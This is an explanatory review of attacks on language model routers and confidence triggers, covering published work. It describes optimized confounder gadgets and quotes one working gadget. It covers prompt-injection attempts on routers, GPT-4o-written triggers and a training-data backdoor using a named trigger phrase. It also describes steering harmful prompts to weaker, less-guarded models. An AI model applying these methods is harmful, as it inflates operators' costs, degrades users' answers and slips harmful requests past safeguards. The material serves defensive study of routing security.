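# Attacks on language model routers and confidence-based triggers

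## How routers and confidence triggers decide, and what an attacker can gain

A language model router is a lightweight program that reads a query and chooses which of several large language models will answer it. Operators use routers because models differ widely in price. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) put the average price per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) at $24.70 for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models on sale, and $0.24 for Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model. Many queries do not need the expensive model, and an operator who can identify them saves a lot of money. On a set of open-ended questions, the paper's best router kept 95 percent of GPT-4's score while sending GPT-4 only 13 percent of the queries. Random assignment had to send it 49 percent to do as well.

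Other systems use the same method for different decisions, through rules called confidence triggers. A chatbot may search a document collection only when the model seems unsure of its answer, and a moderation service may pass a case to a stronger checker or a person only when a small classifier's confidence falls below a set level. In both routers and triggers, a score that takes little compute determines whether an expensive or protective step runs, and whoever writes the input has some influence over that score.

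(The word "router" also names API intermediaries, which relay an application's requests to model providers and can themselves be malicious, as when researchers cited in Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* caught 1 of 28 paid and 8 of 400 free ones injecting harmful code, but that is a different problem.)

### The threshold rule

Write S(x) for the score that a router computes for a query x, and τ for the threshold. With one strong and one weak model the rule is:

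*strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, weak model otherwise.*

In RouteLLM, the score estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. Routers that choose among many models often have no single threshold. According to *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), these routers usually add each model's predicted loss on the query to its cost multiplied by a weight λ, then pick the model with the lowest sum. An attacker still has a boundary to push a query across, because the choice changes when a different model's sum becomes the lowest.

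Nothing in the rule fixes τ. The operator runs the router on a sample of expected queries and picks the value that gives the desired split, a step known as calibration. Suppose ten sample queries receive these (invented) scores:

0.12, 0.18, 0.23, 0.27, 0.29, 0.33, 0.37, 0.42, 0.55, 0.72

Any threshold above 0.29 and no higher than 0.33 sends half of them to the strong model. If τ = 0.31 and every score then shifts by the same amount, with the GPT-4 and Mixtral prices above and queries of equal length, the budget changes as follows.

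| Change in every score | Queries to the strong model | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 4 of 10 | $10.02 |
| none | 5 of 10 | $12.47 |
| +0.05 | 7 of 10 | $17.36 |
| +0.10 | 8 of 10 | $19.81 |
| +0.20 | 10 of 10 | $24.70 |

A change of 0.05 raises the bill by 39 percent, even though the queries are no harder. The size of the increase depends on how many queries score just under the threshold. An operator who calibrates for an even split sets the threshold at the median score, and many queries usually fall just below it.

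A router can exceed its budget without an attack if the kind of queries it receives changes. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) calibrated routers to split queries evenly between the strong and weak models, using queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. When they applied the same thresholds to multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, about 98 percent of the queries went to the strong model. They had to recalibrate each router on each kind of question, and even then the strong model's share of unmodified test queries ranged from 43 to 81 percent. A jump in the strong model's share is therefore not enough for an operator to conclude that someone is attacking the router, because customers may have started asking about something else.

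### The four RouteLLM routers

Most published experiments attack the same four routers, which Ong and colleagues released as open source. All four learn from about 80,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which the team supplemented with labels from benchmark answers or with about 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged. The routers differ in how they calculate a win probability from a query.

Similarity-weighted ranking needs no training in advance. The router computes an embedding of the new query (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), compares it with the embedding of every query in the comparison data, and gives more weight to votes on similar queries. It then uses the weighted votes to fit a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate each contestant's strength from the results of pairwise contests. The gap between the two strengths gives the win probability. The weight is 10 raised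 to the power of one plus the similarity, so a vote on a perfect match counts for 100 and a vote on an unrelated query still counts for 10. Because the pool holds tens of thousands of votes, a few close matches cannot move the result very far.

That probably explains why the thresholds in *RerouteGuard*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), are so close together. They calibrated this router to an even split on multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, open-ended requests and harmful prompts, and all four thresholds fell between 0.2208 and 0.2287. The thresholds for the BERT router, described below, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. When scores bunch together like this, a tiny change in a query's score is enough to send it to a different model. When Shafran and colleagues attacked the similarity-weighted router, its score barely rose, but the queries still changed models.

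Matrix factorization comes from recommender systems, where it uses other people's ratings to predict how a viewer will rate a film. The router learns a vector for each model and combines it with the query's embedding to get a quality score δ(M, q) for model M on query q. The win probability is σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q)), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The BERT router is a conventional text classifier. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, condenses the query into one vector, and a logistic regression on that vector gives the probability.

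The last of the four is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues describe it as predicting an outcome label as its next token. According to Zhang and colleagues, who ran it, it predicts how good the weak model's answer would be on a scale from 1 to 5, and the strong model's win probability is the probability that this score is below 4.

All of these routers are cheap to run. The most expensive, similarity-weighted ranking, adds at most 0.4 percent to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4. A router has to be cheap to save money overall, but its low cost also lets an attacker score thousands of candidate inputs at little expense.

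### Deciding after the answer

These routers choose a model before any has answered, whereas a cascade decides after each answer whether to try another model. In *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a query goes first to a cheap model, and a small scoring model then uses the query and the answer to rate the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets that answer; if not, the query goes to the next model. On a task of predicting gold prices from news headlines, the system accepted an answer from the first model, GPT-J, only if it scored above 0.96, and one from the second, J1-L, only if it scored above 0.37. Otherwise it called GPT-4. This cut the cost by 80 percent compared with using GPT-4 alone and raised accuracy by 1.5 percent.

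A router chooses a model from the text of the query alone, so an attacker with a copy of the router can compute the effect of a change without calling any of the models behind it. A cascade decides after the cheap model has answered, so the attacker has to make that answer worse or cause the scoring model to score it wrongly. A low score brings in the expensive model in a cascade, whereas a high score does so in RouteLLM. The victim of an attack on a cascade pays for every model called along the way, including those whose answers are rejected.

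A confidence trigger usually works like a cascade. The system measures the model's confidence from the probabilities of its words, the agreement between repeated answers or a figure the model gives when asked. If the result falls below a cut-off, the system starts retrieval, escalation or review. Calibration works as before. A company with enough reviewers for 5 percent of its cases sets the cut-off so that 5 percent of a sample falls below it. An attacker who can change the measured confidence can raise it to get a bad case past the reviewers, or lower it for many harmless cases to use up the reviewers' time.

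### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues call any component that directs queries among language models a control plane, after the part of a computer network that decides where traffic should go. They use "control plane integrity" to mean that adversarial queries cannot subvert the component's decisions.

Formally, they define a policy as a condition that is true or false of a series of queries and the models that answered them. In their example, the policy is that the strong model answers at most a fraction ε of the queries. An attacker wins by producing a series of queries that violates the policy. In the unconstrained form of the attack, the attacker can use any queries. In the harder form, called input adaptation, the attacker must modify given queries under a further constraint, such as keeping the answers close to what they would have been without the changes.

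An attacker on the control plane wants to influence which model runs. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a small change to an input that makes a system's output wrong, such as a few altered pixels that make an image classifier give the wrong label. A control-plane attack can succeed even when the answer is flawless, and in input adaptation the attacker wants it to be. Testing a model's answers under attack, however thoroughly, therefore does not test the router in front of it.

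The definition is only as useful as the policy it relies on, though. If the policy only caps calls to the strong model, diverting a harmful query to the weak model doesn't violate it, and even helps the operator stay under the cap. To count that as a breach, the operator needs another condition, such as that no dangerous request ever reaches the weak model, and "dangerous request" is much harder to specify than a percentage. Shafran and colleagues recognize that diverting queries could help an attacker get malicious content past a system that relies on several specialized models, but they leave evaluating such attacks to future work.

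### What the attacker wants

One aim is to run up the application developer's bill, which Shafran and colleagues treat as a kind of denial-of-service attack. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can intercept other people's queries and add text to them, which is a strong assumption. An ordinary user can add text to their own queries, but can send them only as fast as the application accepts them.

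A user may also want the strong model's answers for less than direct access costs. Suppose an application charges 1 cent a query, while direct access to the strong model costs 3 cents. The application can charge this little because it sends most queries to a cheaper model. A user who gets every query sent to the strong model saves 2 cents per query, and the application bears the loss. The user benefits only if the text added to influence the router doesn't also make the strong model's answer worse.

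An attacker can also degrade other people's answers by getting their hard questions sent to the weak model. The damage depends on how much worse the weak model is than the strong one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 58 of 100 school mathematics problems and Mixtral solved 14, but on multiple-choice questions the gap was only 73 to 60.

Pushing queries to the weaker model also helps an attacker who wants a harmful answer and expects that model to be less well guarded. In this pair, 250 harmful prompts, many of them using known jailbreak techniques, had a success rate of 10.4 percent against GPT-4o and 76 percent against Mixtral. With confidence triggers, the attacker gains by keeping the trigger from firing, so that no search turns up a contradicting document and no reviewer sees the case.

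These aims require pushing the score in opposite directions. An attack that forces queries to an expensive model is a concern for whoever pays the bill, but it is only weak evidence that an attacker can force harmful queries to a cheaper one.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the router's design and parameters and can optimize against it directly, which is realistic for open-source routers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker sees the router's scores but not its design or parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees none of these, though papers differ on what else the term means. Shafran and colleagues assume an attacker who never contacts the target before the attack and works out the added text on a surrogate router trained on similar data. Zhang and colleagues describe a "box-free" attacker who uses no router and instead asks a language model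 to summarize what complex queries look like. Tang and colleagues allow the attacker to query the target a limited number of times and observe which model it picks.

That last assumption is often realistic, because commercial routing services usually tell customers which model answered so that they can check the bill. OpenAI's GPT-5-Auto does not, so Tang and colleagues had to attack it with text they had optimized against OpenRouter, a commercial service that does. Readers therefore need to know what the attacker could see before comparing success rates from "black-box" experiments.

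An attacker can also act before a router is trained. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* that routers learn from the ratings of anonymous visitors, so a visitor who submits dishonest ratings can influence what a future router learns.

### Perplexity

Attacks at the time of use mostly work by adding text to a query, and when an optimizer picks the tokens (as it does for the sequences that Shafran and colleagues call confounder gadgets) the result tends to look like gibberish. The standard measure of this is perplexity. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N,

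*perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )*

If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for predictable prose and very high for random strings. Shafran and colleagues compute it with GPT-2, a 2019 model small enough to run on every incoming query.

Perplexity is used both to look for suspicious queries and to check that the answers to modified queries still read naturally. It is a crude measure for both purposes. A fluent but false answer has low perplexity, and the answers of strong and weak models tend to score about the same. An honest query that includes a line of code or a list of part numbers may well have higher perplexity than a careful attacker's query. If a filter rejects queries above some perplexity, an attacker can optimize against that threshold too.

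## Token sequences that push queries to the expensive model

Ten meaningless tokens in front of a query are often enough to make a router choose the strong model. Shafran and colleagues demonstrated this in the same paper that introduced control plane integrity, which they posted in January 2025 and presented at the Conference on Language Modeling later that year. One of their confounder gadgets, made for the BERT router, reads:

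*contiene DEM USERNAME fourteen chees 781 consultants 200 inici DOJ*

The same token sequence works on most queries, so an attacker has to find it only once. The search takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

### The search

The search starts from a dummy sequence of ten exclamation marks and repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the ten positions at random.
2. Make 32 copies of the current sequence, and in each copy replace the token at that position with one drawn at random from the vocabulary.
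3. Put each copy in front of the query, do the same with the current sequence, and compute the router's score for all 33 results.
4. Keep the sequence with the highest score.

It ends after 100 rounds, or sooner if 25 rounds pass without a change. Write c for the current gadget, x for the query, c‖x for the two joined together and B for the set of 33 sequences. Each round then sets

*c ← the member c′ of B with the highest S(c′‖x).*

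Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exclamation marks and the query together score 0.20. In the first round, the search picks the fourth position, and the best of the 32 replacements scores 0.23, so it keeps that token. In the second round, it picks the ninth position, but no replacement beats 0.23, so nothing changes. The score can never fall because the current sequence is always one of the candidates. A full run tries at most 3,200 new candidates, a tiny fraction of all possible ten-token sequences, but the search settled on a good one after 58 rounds on average.

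Shafran and colleagues call this the white-box version of their attack, but none of the steps uses the router's parameters, so an attacker who sees only the scores could run the same search. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold either, though knowing it would let them stop as soon as the score passes it. Without it, they can keep searching for the highest score possible.

On a machine with one Nvidia A40 processor, generating a gadget took about 31 minutes for the similarity-weighted router, 9 for the matrix factorization router and 6 for the fine-tuned Llama router. The paper also gives 9 minutes for the BERT router, but this is inconsistent with its reported 0.8 seconds per round, at which 100 rounds would take 80 seconds. Either way, the time is trivial for anyone who expects to send more than a few queries.

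Because the positions and tokens are random, each run produces a different gadget, and these gadgets work about equally well. An operator therefore gains very little by blocking one known gadget.

### One gadget for every query

The search described above has to be repeated for each query, and half an hour of computing is too long to spend sending one query to the expensive model. Shafran and colleagues therefore left the query out of the search. They looked for the gadget with the highest score by itself, S(c), and put it in front of every query. A fixed piece of text that works on many different queries is called a universal trigger.

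Shafran and colleagues found that, for some routers, many queries lowered the score when added to the gadget, so these routers don't simply treat longer text as harder. The attack still works because the gadget alone scores well above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.31, an easy query scores 0.15 and the gadget alone scores 0.80 (again, invented numbers). If the two together score 0.45, the router still sends the query to the strong model. The attacker only has to run the search long enough to find a gadget with that kind of margin.

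An attacker with a universal trigger will usually add it to every query, because they can't tell which ones the router would have sent to the strong model anyway. That would be a mistake if the trigger often moved queries from the strong model to the weak one, so the experiments had to measure switches in both directions.

### Results against a known router

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers with 72 open-ended requests, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 school mathematics problems. They removed questions that closely resembled the routers' training data and kept the test questions separate from those used for calibration. They calibrated each router to split queries evenly between the two models, made ten universal gadgets for it, and averaged the results.

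The main measure is the upgrade rate, which is the percentage of queries originally sent to the weak model that the gadget moves to the strong one.

| Router | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 73 | 95 | 94 |

The gadget moved no queries from the strong model to the weak one. It failed only when it did not raise a query's score enough, so the query stayed with the weak model. The attack was least effective against the Llama router on open-ended requests, where the strong model's share of queries still rose from 57 to 88 percent.

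Some of these percentages are based on few queries. The similarity-weighted router already sent 81 percent of the open-ended requests to the strong model, so its 100 percent rate there covers only about 14 requests. The results are consistent enough across routers and question types that the small samples hardly affect the general finding. A bigger limitation is that every threshold was chosen to split queries evenly between the two models. An operator who reserves the strong model for the hardest tenth of queries would set a higher threshold, and a gadget that raises a query's score just past the median might not clear it.

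An attacker with more computing time can search for a separate token sequence for each query. This moved every query to the expensive model in eleven of the twelve combinations of router and question type, and 96 percent of queries in the twelfth.

### What happens without a search

Shafran and colleagues tested whether odd text other than a gadget would also push queries to the expensive model, using ten exclamation marks and ten tokens drawn at random. The exclamation marks upgraded between 0 and 21 percent of the multiple-choice and mathematics questions, depending on the router. Random tokens did much better, upgrading between 34 and 58 percent of mathematics problems. On open-ended requests, they upgraded 97 percent of queries on the similarity-weighted router, 62 percent on the BERT router and 38 percent on the Llama router.

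Random tokens can push some queries to the expensive model, and searching for effective tokens pushes more. The gain from searching varies widely between routers. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the upgrade rate on the BERT router from 14 percent with random tokens to 100 percent, but on the Llama router only from 68 to 95 percent.

Another simple attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a language model reads. It often works on chatbots. Shafran and colleagues tried it on routers with four instructions that asked the router to treat the query as complex and get a high-quality answer. They wrote two of the instructions and had Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o write the others.

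Most of the instructions failed, and many had the opposite effect. None of the four upgraded any queries on the matrix-factorization router, and on mathematics problems all four made it send the weak model every query it had previously sent to the strong one. On the similarity-weighted router, the instructions upgraded all the open-ended requests, but random tokens upgraded nearly all of them too. On mathematics, the instructions upgraded at most 6 percent of that router's queries and downgraded 46 to 77 percent.

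This makes sense because three of the four routers, unlike chatbots, have not been trained to follow instructions, so they process a request for careful treatment like any other text. An ordinary English sentence may even make a query look easier, though Shafran and colleagues did not test that explanation. The Llama router is built from a model that can follow instructions, but it was trained to predict a score, and the four instructions upgraded no more than 9 percent of its mathematics problems.

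The plain instruction written by Gemini was an exception on the BERT router. It upgraded all of the open-ended requests and multiple-choice questions and 98 percent of the mathematics problems, and it downgraded none, which is as good as an optimized gadget. GPT-4o's instruction had the same purpose, but on the same router it upgraded no multiple-choice or mathematics questions and downgraded 66 and 95 percent of them, respectively. The router was evidently not responding to what the sentences asked for. An attacker can't count on finding a sentence like Gemini's by luck, but a fluent sentence is harder to filter out than a string of fragments.

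### Why nonsense looks difficult

Zhang and colleagues found that successful triggers often exploit the signs of complexity that routers rely on. A router can recognize these signs without understanding the question. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) found that a BERT-based router sent all coding and mathematics queries to the most powerful model, including those that a simpler model could have handled. The router was responding more to the category of the question than to its difficulty.

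The published gadgets fit this account reasonably well. Many of their tokens look like pieces of program code, such as *numberOf*, *_METADATA* and *unwrap*, mixed with fragments of several languages. But random token sequences also contain plenty of code and foreign words, yet work less well, so resemblance to code can't be the whole explanation.

Shafran and colleagues also tried a version of the search that drew replacement tokens according to how often they occur in Wikipedia text, rather than with equal probability. The resulting gadgets looked more like English, but most of them worked less well. On multiple-choice questions, the upgrade rate on the matrix-factorization router fell from 78 to 41 percent. The team guesses that less natural text disrupts the routers more. A perplexity filter can also catch such text more easily.

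Longer gadgets also upgraded more queries. The average upgrade rate was 93.9 percent with ten tokens, 95.8 percent with 20 and 98.2 percent with 50. With only five tokens, the search could not start because no replacement changed the router's score. The gadget's position made less difference. In most cases, gadgets worked about as well after the query as before it. On the Llama router's open-ended requests, they worked better after the query, upgrading 84 percent instead of 73 percent.

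### The answers

To test whether a gadget makes the strong model's answers worse, Shafran and colleagues ran the modified queries through several pairs of models and scored the answers. Most tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, as the strong model, because generating hundreds of thousands of words with GPT-4 would have been expensive. The ranges below show the percentage of correct answers before and after the attack across the four routers.

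| Strong model | Weak model | Multiple choice | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 61–67 → 64–66 | 44–50 → 63–67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | 51–59 → 63–66 | 37–45 → 63–67 |
| GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x7B | 76–78 → 81–84 | 62–68 → 85–90 |

The answers improved where the strong model was much better than the weak one and otherwise stayed about the same. Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral are nearly equal on multiple-choice questions (66 and 64 percent), so an attacker gains little by switching between them. The gap is larger on mathematics, where they score 57 and 33 percent. On open-ended requests, where GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10, no average score changed by more than 0.2 points.

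After the attack, nearly all the mathematics problems went to Llama-3.1-8B, yet the scores of 63 to 67 percent are higher than the 57 percent that Shafran and colleagues report for that model alone. Perhaps the two figures come from different samples of problems. The improvement is too large to be explained entirely by such a difference, but its exact size is uncertain. The GPT-4 tests used only three of each router's ten gadgets.

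The models' answers sometimes mentioned the gadget. One referred to a "jumbled mix of characters" before answering the actual question. Refusals were very rare. Developers build language models to cope with typing errors and stray text, but the routers in front of them are not comparably robust.

A customer who wants strong-model answers at a lower price therefore loses almost nothing by adding a gadget.

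### Routers the attacker has not seen

Shafran and colleagues tested the attack on unknown routers by using each router in turn as the surrogate and trying its gadgets on the other three. The average upgrade rate fell from 93.9 to 70.2 percent. It was 57 percent on multiple-choice questions and 73 percent on mathematics, which implies about 80 percent on open-ended requests. Downgrades remained rare, averaging 1.2 percent.

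Multiple-choice questions gave the lowest rates and showed the differences between routers most clearly. Each column below is a target router, and each row shows where the gadget came from. Where the row and column are the same router, the attacker knew the target.

| Source of the gadget | Similarity-weighted | Matrix factorization | BERT | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, no search | 49 | 6 | 14 | 68 |
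| Similarity-weighted | 90 | 66 | 44 | 81 |
| Matrix factorization | 82 | 78 | 56 | 74 |
| BERT | 64 | 16 | 100 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 53 | 20 | 46 | 95 |

Shafran and colleagues conclude from the high upgrade rates that the attack transfers, but the finding looks weaker when compared with random tokens, which require no search and sometimes worked about as well. On the Llama router, gadgets from other routers upgraded 74 to 81 percent of queries, while random tokens upgraded 68 percent. Against the similarity-weighted router, gadgets made on the Llama router did no better than random tokens, within the margin of error.

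Elsewhere, the search clearly helped. Gadgets from the similarity-weighted router upgraded 66 percent of queries on the matrix-factorization router, while random tokens upgraded 6 percent. Both routers work from embeddings, which may be why gadgets transfer so easily between them in both directions. Across the four targets, random tokens upgraded an average of 34 percent of multiple-choice questions, transferred gadgets 57 percent, and gadgets made on the target itself 91 percent. On mathematics, the figures were 42.5, 73 and 98 percent. Transferred gadgets thus kept roughly half of the search's advantage over random tokens.

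Shafran and colleagues also write that the Llama router has the lowest rates, perhaps because it is the most complex of the four. For multiple-choice questions, that is true only of gadgets made on it. It was the easiest router to fool with a gadget from another router, so their remark is a poor reason for an operator to choose it as the safest option.

Longer gadgets also transferred better between routers. Using 20 tokens raised the average upgrade rate from 70.2 to 81.3 percent, and using 50 raised it to 84.2. This gain is much larger than in the white-box tests, so an attacker with a surrogate could probably do better than the main results show. Using a separate gadget for each query had mixed effects. It raised the rate from 66 to 96 percent when the surrogate was the similarity-weighted router and the target was the matrix factorization router on multiple-choice questions, but lowered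 it from 46 to 30 percent when the surrogate was the Llama router and the target was BERT. Shafran and colleagues suspect that such gadgets fit the surrogate too closely.

The application's own prompt can also make a gadget less effective. For the multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the researchers added instructions about the answer format, normally before the gadget. When they put these instructions between the gadget and the question, the average transfer rate fell from 57 to 49 percent on multiple-choice questions and from 73 to 64 percent on mathematics. Real applications often wrap a user's text in much longer instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how well a gadget would work inside those.

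When a gadget fails to transfer to another router, the query still goes to the weaker model, now with junk tokens added. Gadgets from the BERT router upgraded only 16 percent of multiple-choice queries on the matrix-factorization router, and accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the pair of models. Accuracy held steady or rose in most other combinations, and on mathematics it rose in all of them.

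In all of these tests, however, the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target, which favors the attacker. Routers that companies built independently are a harder test.

### Commercial services in late 2024

Shafran and colleagues tested their 40 gadgets, ten from each open-source router, on commercial routing services, without optimizing anything against those services. They used the 72 open-ended requests in every test. The results varied far more than on the open-source routers.

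Unify let customers weight quality, cost and speed. The researchers set it to choose between GPT-4o and Mixtral and adjusted the weights until 49 percent of the unmodified requests went to GPT-4o. Gadgets from the four open-source routers then upgraded 79, 88, 91 and 89 percent of the remaining requests, with no downgrades. The cost of processing all 72 requests rose by a factor of about 1.7, from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23. Unify had trained its scoring model on different prompts from those used for the RouteLLM routers, with a language model as the judge, so the attack does not need shared training data. But Shafran and colleagues report no test of random tokens on Unify. Random tokens had worked well against some of the open-source routers on open-ended requests, and they might have worked here too.

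The gadgets had much less effect on NotDiamond. When choosing between GPT-4o and Mixtral, it sent 82 percent of the unmodified requests to GPT-4o. The gadgets upgraded 15 to 21 percent of the rest (two or three of 13 requests) and downgraded 1 to 3 percent of those that had gone to GPT-4o (up to two of 59). When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-mini, the original split was closer to even, at 54 to 46 percent, but the gadgets still upgraded only 13 to 16 percent and downgraded 3 to 6 percent. The attack is better described as barely effective against NotDiamond, since a net change of one or two requests in 72 is of little value to an attacker. Shafran and colleagues conclude that it is still effective, though less so than against Unify.

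OpenRouter chose among Llama-3-70b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It sent 96 percent of the unmodified requests to Llama, 4 percent to GPT-4o and none to Claude. Each gadget either moved every request to GPT-4o or had no effect. Four of the ten gadgets from the similarity-weighted router worked, along with two from matrix factorization, three from the Llama router and none from BERT. A working gadget raised the bill from $0.03 to $0.25. Shafran and colleagues could not explain the differences between gadgets because OpenRouter had published little about how its router chose a model.

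Even with only nine successes in 40, an attacker who could see which model answered could have identified the working gadgets by sending one test request per gadget, because each gadget worked on all the requests or on none. Shafran and colleagues do not allow their attacker such test requests.

The difference in cost between Unify and OpenRouter has more to do with their settings than with the gadgets. Let p be the share of requests that already go to the strong model. If requests cost about the same on a given model, an attack that moves everything to the strong model can multiply the bill by at most 1/p. This limit was about 2 for Unify, where p = 0.49, and about 1.2 for NotDiamond in the GPT-4o test, so even a perfect attack on NotDiamond would have added little more than a fifth to the bill. OpenRouter saved the most money because it sent almost everything to a cheap model, Llama-3-70b.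 An attack could have reached its limit of 25 only if Llama-3-70b had been free. The attack can therefore raise the bill by a larger factor when a router saves a lot of money than when it saves very little.

The researchers also planned to test Martian, a service that was supposed to accept a list of models and a maximum price. In November 2024 it appeared to ignore the list and send every request to the same model. The answers were identical whether the researchers listed one model or several, so they left Martian out of the evaluation and reported the apparent fault to the company.

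These results describe services as they stood in late 2024, and the models they chose among are now well out of date. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, lists Unify, NotDiamond and OpenRouter as affected in its catalogue of attacks, but it relies on the original paper and doesn't claim to have reproduced the results. Zhang and colleagues have since measured average success rates above 80 percent for three attack methods against four routers, which supports the general finding but doesn't confirm the commercial results. Shafran and colleagues report no reply from any of the companies, and it is not publicly known whether these tests led any of them to change its router. The old gadgets may no longer work on any of these services. A new search would take only minutes, but the attacker would need a surrogate that resembles the current router, and the 2024 tests give little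 indication of how similar it must be.

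## Attacks on a router during training and in use

Shafran and colleagues attacked routers that were already trained. Two months later, in March 2025, Lin and colleagues published a study that also covered attacks during training, when a router learns from votes. All the attacks in this study aim to send easy questions to the expensive model. Two of them work at query time and, like a confounder gadget, put a fixed prefix in front of every question.

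### A trigger found with gradients

The first attack requires the router's parameters. The attacker collects M simple questions q₁ to q_M and looks for the trigger t that moves the largest share of them past the threshold:

*maximize over t: (number of questions qᵢ with S(t‖qᵢ) > τ) / M*

Lin and colleagues based the search on HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, and on later work that extended it to universal triggers. Methods of this kind use the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as each number in a token's embedding changes. Let e be the embedding of the token now at some position and g the gradient there. Replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ should change the score by about

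*(e′ − e) · g*

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. If e = (0.1, 0.3), e′ = (0.6, 0.1) and g = (0.4, −0.2), the predicted rise is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.24. The attacker computes g once and can then rank the whole vocabulary with simple multiplications. Random token search needs only the router's scores, but it tries 32 replacements per round without any estimate of which are promising. The gradient estimate is rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large one. Attackers therefore usually check the best few candidates on the router itself.

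The paper's introduction gives the highest success rate at query time as 72.77 percent, but its results table gives 76.50 percent. Random search had already upgraded 73 to 95 percent of queries on the fine-tuned Llama router. The two teams used different questions and thresholds, so these figures don't show which search is better, but they give an attacker little reason to prefer the search that needs more access.

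### A trigger written by GPT-4o

In the second attack, the attacker knows nothing about the target router. The attacker runs queries through other routers on their own machine and collects those that the routers send to the strong model with high confidence. GPT-4o then summarizes what these queries have in common and uses the summary to write openings for other questions.

Lin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring queries tend to have long sentences and words such as "instruction" and "definition". One typical query starts "Below is an instruction that describes a task, paired with an input". GPT-4o's triggers are requests to analyze a sentence, change the form of a text (for example, by translating it), or make edits step by step. The attack succeeded up to 68.75 percent of the time against routers built on deep neural networks, and 30.21 percent against the similarity-weighted router.

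These readable triggers worked better than most of the plain instructions that Shafran and colleagues had tried. Perhaps this is because GPT-4o's triggers resemble, in form, the queries that routers already score as hard, while the plain instructions were requests for careful treatment.

It is unclear how much the summary contributes, because the success rate counts every triggered question that reaches the strong model, without subtracting a baseline. In the earlier experiments on multiple-choice questions, ten random tokens upgraded 49 percent of queries on the similarity-weighted router and 68 percent on the Llama router. Those experiments used different questions, but a comparison with random text is still needed to tell whether the wording of the GPT-4o triggers matters.

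### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. To plant one in a router, Lin and colleagues changed the training data as follows:

1. They picked the questions on which the strong model was least likely to beat the weak one.
2. They copied each question and put the nonsense phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" in front of the copy.
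3. They labeled the copy as a win for the strong model.
4. They left the original question in the data with its true label.

The training data then contains the same easy question twice, with opposite labels, and only the phrase distinguishes the two copies. The router therefore learns to associate the phrase with the strong, expensive model. Once the router is in use, the attacker can send any easy question to that model by putting the phrase in front of the question. The attacker doesn't need to know the router's design or change the training process.

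The researchers trained the routers on Chatbot Arena votes and some of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, and added the trigger to 10 percent of the data. They tested three of the four RouteLLM routers, leaving out BERT. In the table below, the middle column is in percentage points and the other figures are percentages.

| Router | Accuracy lost to poisoning, no trigger | Accuracy lost when a clean router sees the trigger | Attack success |
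|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted, 3-word trigger | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-weighted, 25-token trigger | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.31 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.20 | 0.08 | 85.91 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 4.79 | 0.85 | 97.93 |

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because none of its questions contain the trigger phrase. For every 1,000 queries that a clean matrix factorization router sends to the right model, the poisoned version sends about two fewer correctly. The poisoned Llama router sends about 48 fewer correctly, which is enough to notice, but an operator would need a clean version of the same router for comparison. An operator who has trained only on the poisoned data would probably attribute the errors to an imperfect router.

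The middle column is a control. The phrase barely affects a router trained on clean data, so it doesn't make questions look hard by itself, and the high success rates must come from the poisoning.

Choosing the easiest questions helped the attack slightly. When the team poisoned a random 10 percent instead, the attack still succeeded 77.50 percent of the time on the matrix factorization router and 92.18 percent on the Llama router. However, random poisoning reduced accuracy more, with a 7.23 percent drop on the Llama router.

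The study tested only a 10 percent poisoning rate, which requires a lot of poisoned data. Ong and colleagues had about 65,000 Arena comparisons after cleaning and about 120,000 judged by GPT-4. If the 10 percent refers to the whole training set, an attacker would need roughly 8,000 to 10,000 false entries. All of them would have to come through Arena, since outsiders cannot add to the GPT-4 judgments.

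### Which routers were most robust

Lin and colleagues rank routers built on deep neural networks as the least robust to attacks and the similarity-weighted router as the most robust, both at query time and in training. They argue that a network that extracts features from text well also picks up triggers well, while a similarity-weighted router has no learned parameters for an attacker to manipulate. In their two-dimensional plots of the routers' decisions, clean and triggered questions lay close together for the similarity-weighted router, and a longer trigger moved them apart.

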